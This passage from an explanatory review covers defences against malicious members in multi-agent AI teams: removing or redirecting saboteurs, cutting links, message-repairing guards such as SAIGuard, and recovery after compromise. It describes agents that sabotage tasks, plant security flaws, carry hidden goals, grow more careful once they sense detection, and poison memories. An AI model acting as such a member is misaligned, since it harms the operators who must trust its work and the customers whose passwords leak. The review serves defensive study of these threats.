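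They tested removal and redirection on teams with a member that argued for a worse option. On knowledge questions and arithmetic, removal raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings. The attack had lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 12 to 16 points, so a gain of that size recovers most of the loss. But on the HumanEval programming problems, removal made teams less accurate than they were with the saboteur still present, under all three communication structures, while redirection raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

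Xie and colleagues suggest that programming benefits more from an extra agent. This is plausible for the behaviour they tested, because a member that prefers a clumsy solution may still write working code, but it is a poor guide to handling a member that plants security flaws. All three structures gained from redirection, but the gains are small compared with each score's standard error of 4 to 5 points.

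Redirection makes sense for an infected member, which has no reason to defend a false claim after being corrected. A member with a hidden goal might instead become more careful, because it would learn from a reminder of its role that someone had noticed. Xie and colleagues did not test redirection on the other three covert behaviours or on members trained to pursue a hidden goal.

Whether to remove a suspect also depends on how likely the accusation is to be right. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is malicious, *G* the harm avoided by removing a malicious member, and *L* the harm done by removing an honest one. Removal is worthwhile if

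*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

If removing a saboteur gains 10 points of accuracy and removing an honest member loses 2, removal helps on average only when *p*, the probability that the suspect is malicious, exceeds 2/12, or 17%. At 1.8%, the share of correct alarms in the earlier example, removal makes sense only if a malicious member does more than 55 times as much harm as the loss of an honest one. That may be true for a password page, but not for most work. A weak alarm better justifies actions that do little damage when wrong, such as rerunning a test or blocking one tool call. In *ORBIT*, agents usually found another way to finish after a false block.

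### Cutting links and repairing messages

A company can also keep a suspect in the team but stop it from influencing others. Most of the graph detectors do this by cutting the suspect's links or isolating it altogether. Shi and colleagues object that this may come too late to prevent a leak, and that isolating a member also cuts off information the others need, especially if that member has a central role. In a centralized coding team, cutting the planner's links would stop all work.

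Their system, SAIGuard, checks messages before delivery, so it can repair the communication instead. It blocks or replaces malicious messages from outside. If someone has altered a message between two honest members, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again. The table gives averages over four kinds of attack and four communication structures.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Task accuracy |
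|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 20.3% | 76.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 89.8% |

Acting early seems to have helped. Attacks on members' memories succeeded more often against the rival defences as the discussion went on, while their success rate against SAIGuard was still between 2% and 5% after the last round. But the table doesn't show that repairing messages preserves much more of a team's work than isolating members does. The three defences that isolate members also raised accuracy by 12 to 16 points, and SAIGuard's lead is largest on the kinds of attack that it was also far better at stopping.

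A fairer comparison uses the attacks that SAIGuard and its closest rival, XG-Guard, stopped about equally often. Under malicious instructions, accuracy was 88.0% with SAIGuard and 87.0% with XG-Guard. Under altered messages, it was 89.0% and 87.0%. Isolation therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. The loss would probably be larger in a coding team. Shi and colleagues used teams of eight, and on the multiple-choice and mathematics questions they counted a team as right if at least half its members were. Such a team can lose a member without much harm, but if a coding team's only tester is isolated, nobody tests the code.

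Asking the sender to redo a message works only if the sender is honest. A malicious coder would send another harmful message, perhaps better disguised. The Inspector in the 2024 study of faulty agents avoids this problem by correcting the message on its own, but then the company has to trust the Inspector.

### Five questions about a response

Yang and colleagues propose describing any defence by which path it guards, what it can observe, what it can stop and when, what must be trustworthy for it to work, and how the team recovers if the defence fails. The table applies these questions to the four responses.

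| Response | Path guarded | What it must see | What it can stop | What it must trust | What is left to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the member | All its later influence | Enough to name the right member | Its later messages and actions | The accusation | Claims others have adopted, and the missing role |
| Redirect the member | Its later contributions | Its messages before and after the correction | Honest errors and infection, perhaps not a hidden goal | The member's cooperation | Its earlier work |
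| Cut a link | Influence along that link | Who reaches whom, including through shared files | Spread to that recipient | That no other route exists | Claims delivered before the cut, and lost information |
| Block or regenerate a message | One delivery | The message and its recipient | Its effect on the recipient | For regeneration, an honest sender | The effects of any message it missed |

Leaving other routes open is a common weakness. If the company cuts the link from the first coder to the second, the false claim can still reach the second coder through the planner or a comment in a shared file. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step of an attack doesn't protect a team while another route to the same harm stays open.

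### Repairing what the suspect left behind

Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Even after the operator stops a malicious member, its influence may survive in other members' memories, in files, in passwords and permissions it passed on, or in new agents it started. To recover, the operator has to find all of these, withdraw the permissions, repair the files and memories, and then check that the system is safe again.

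After removing the first coder, the company would still have a plan that mentions a limit on reset requests, server code without one, and a test list with a gap. It could correct each item if it had recorded what depended on the false claim. Without such records, it could return the whole project to an earlier version, but it would lose the honest work done since.

To choose that version, the company needs to know roughly when the trouble began. DeFA named the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs and came within three steps in 71.7%. Undoing the step it named, the three steps before it and everything after it would therefore have removed the decisive error in at least 71.7% of those runs. The team could repeat the error if the malicious member, or the web page that misled the team, were still there. A rollback also can't retrieve customers' passwords that have already left the company,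 so the company would have to reset them and warn the customers.
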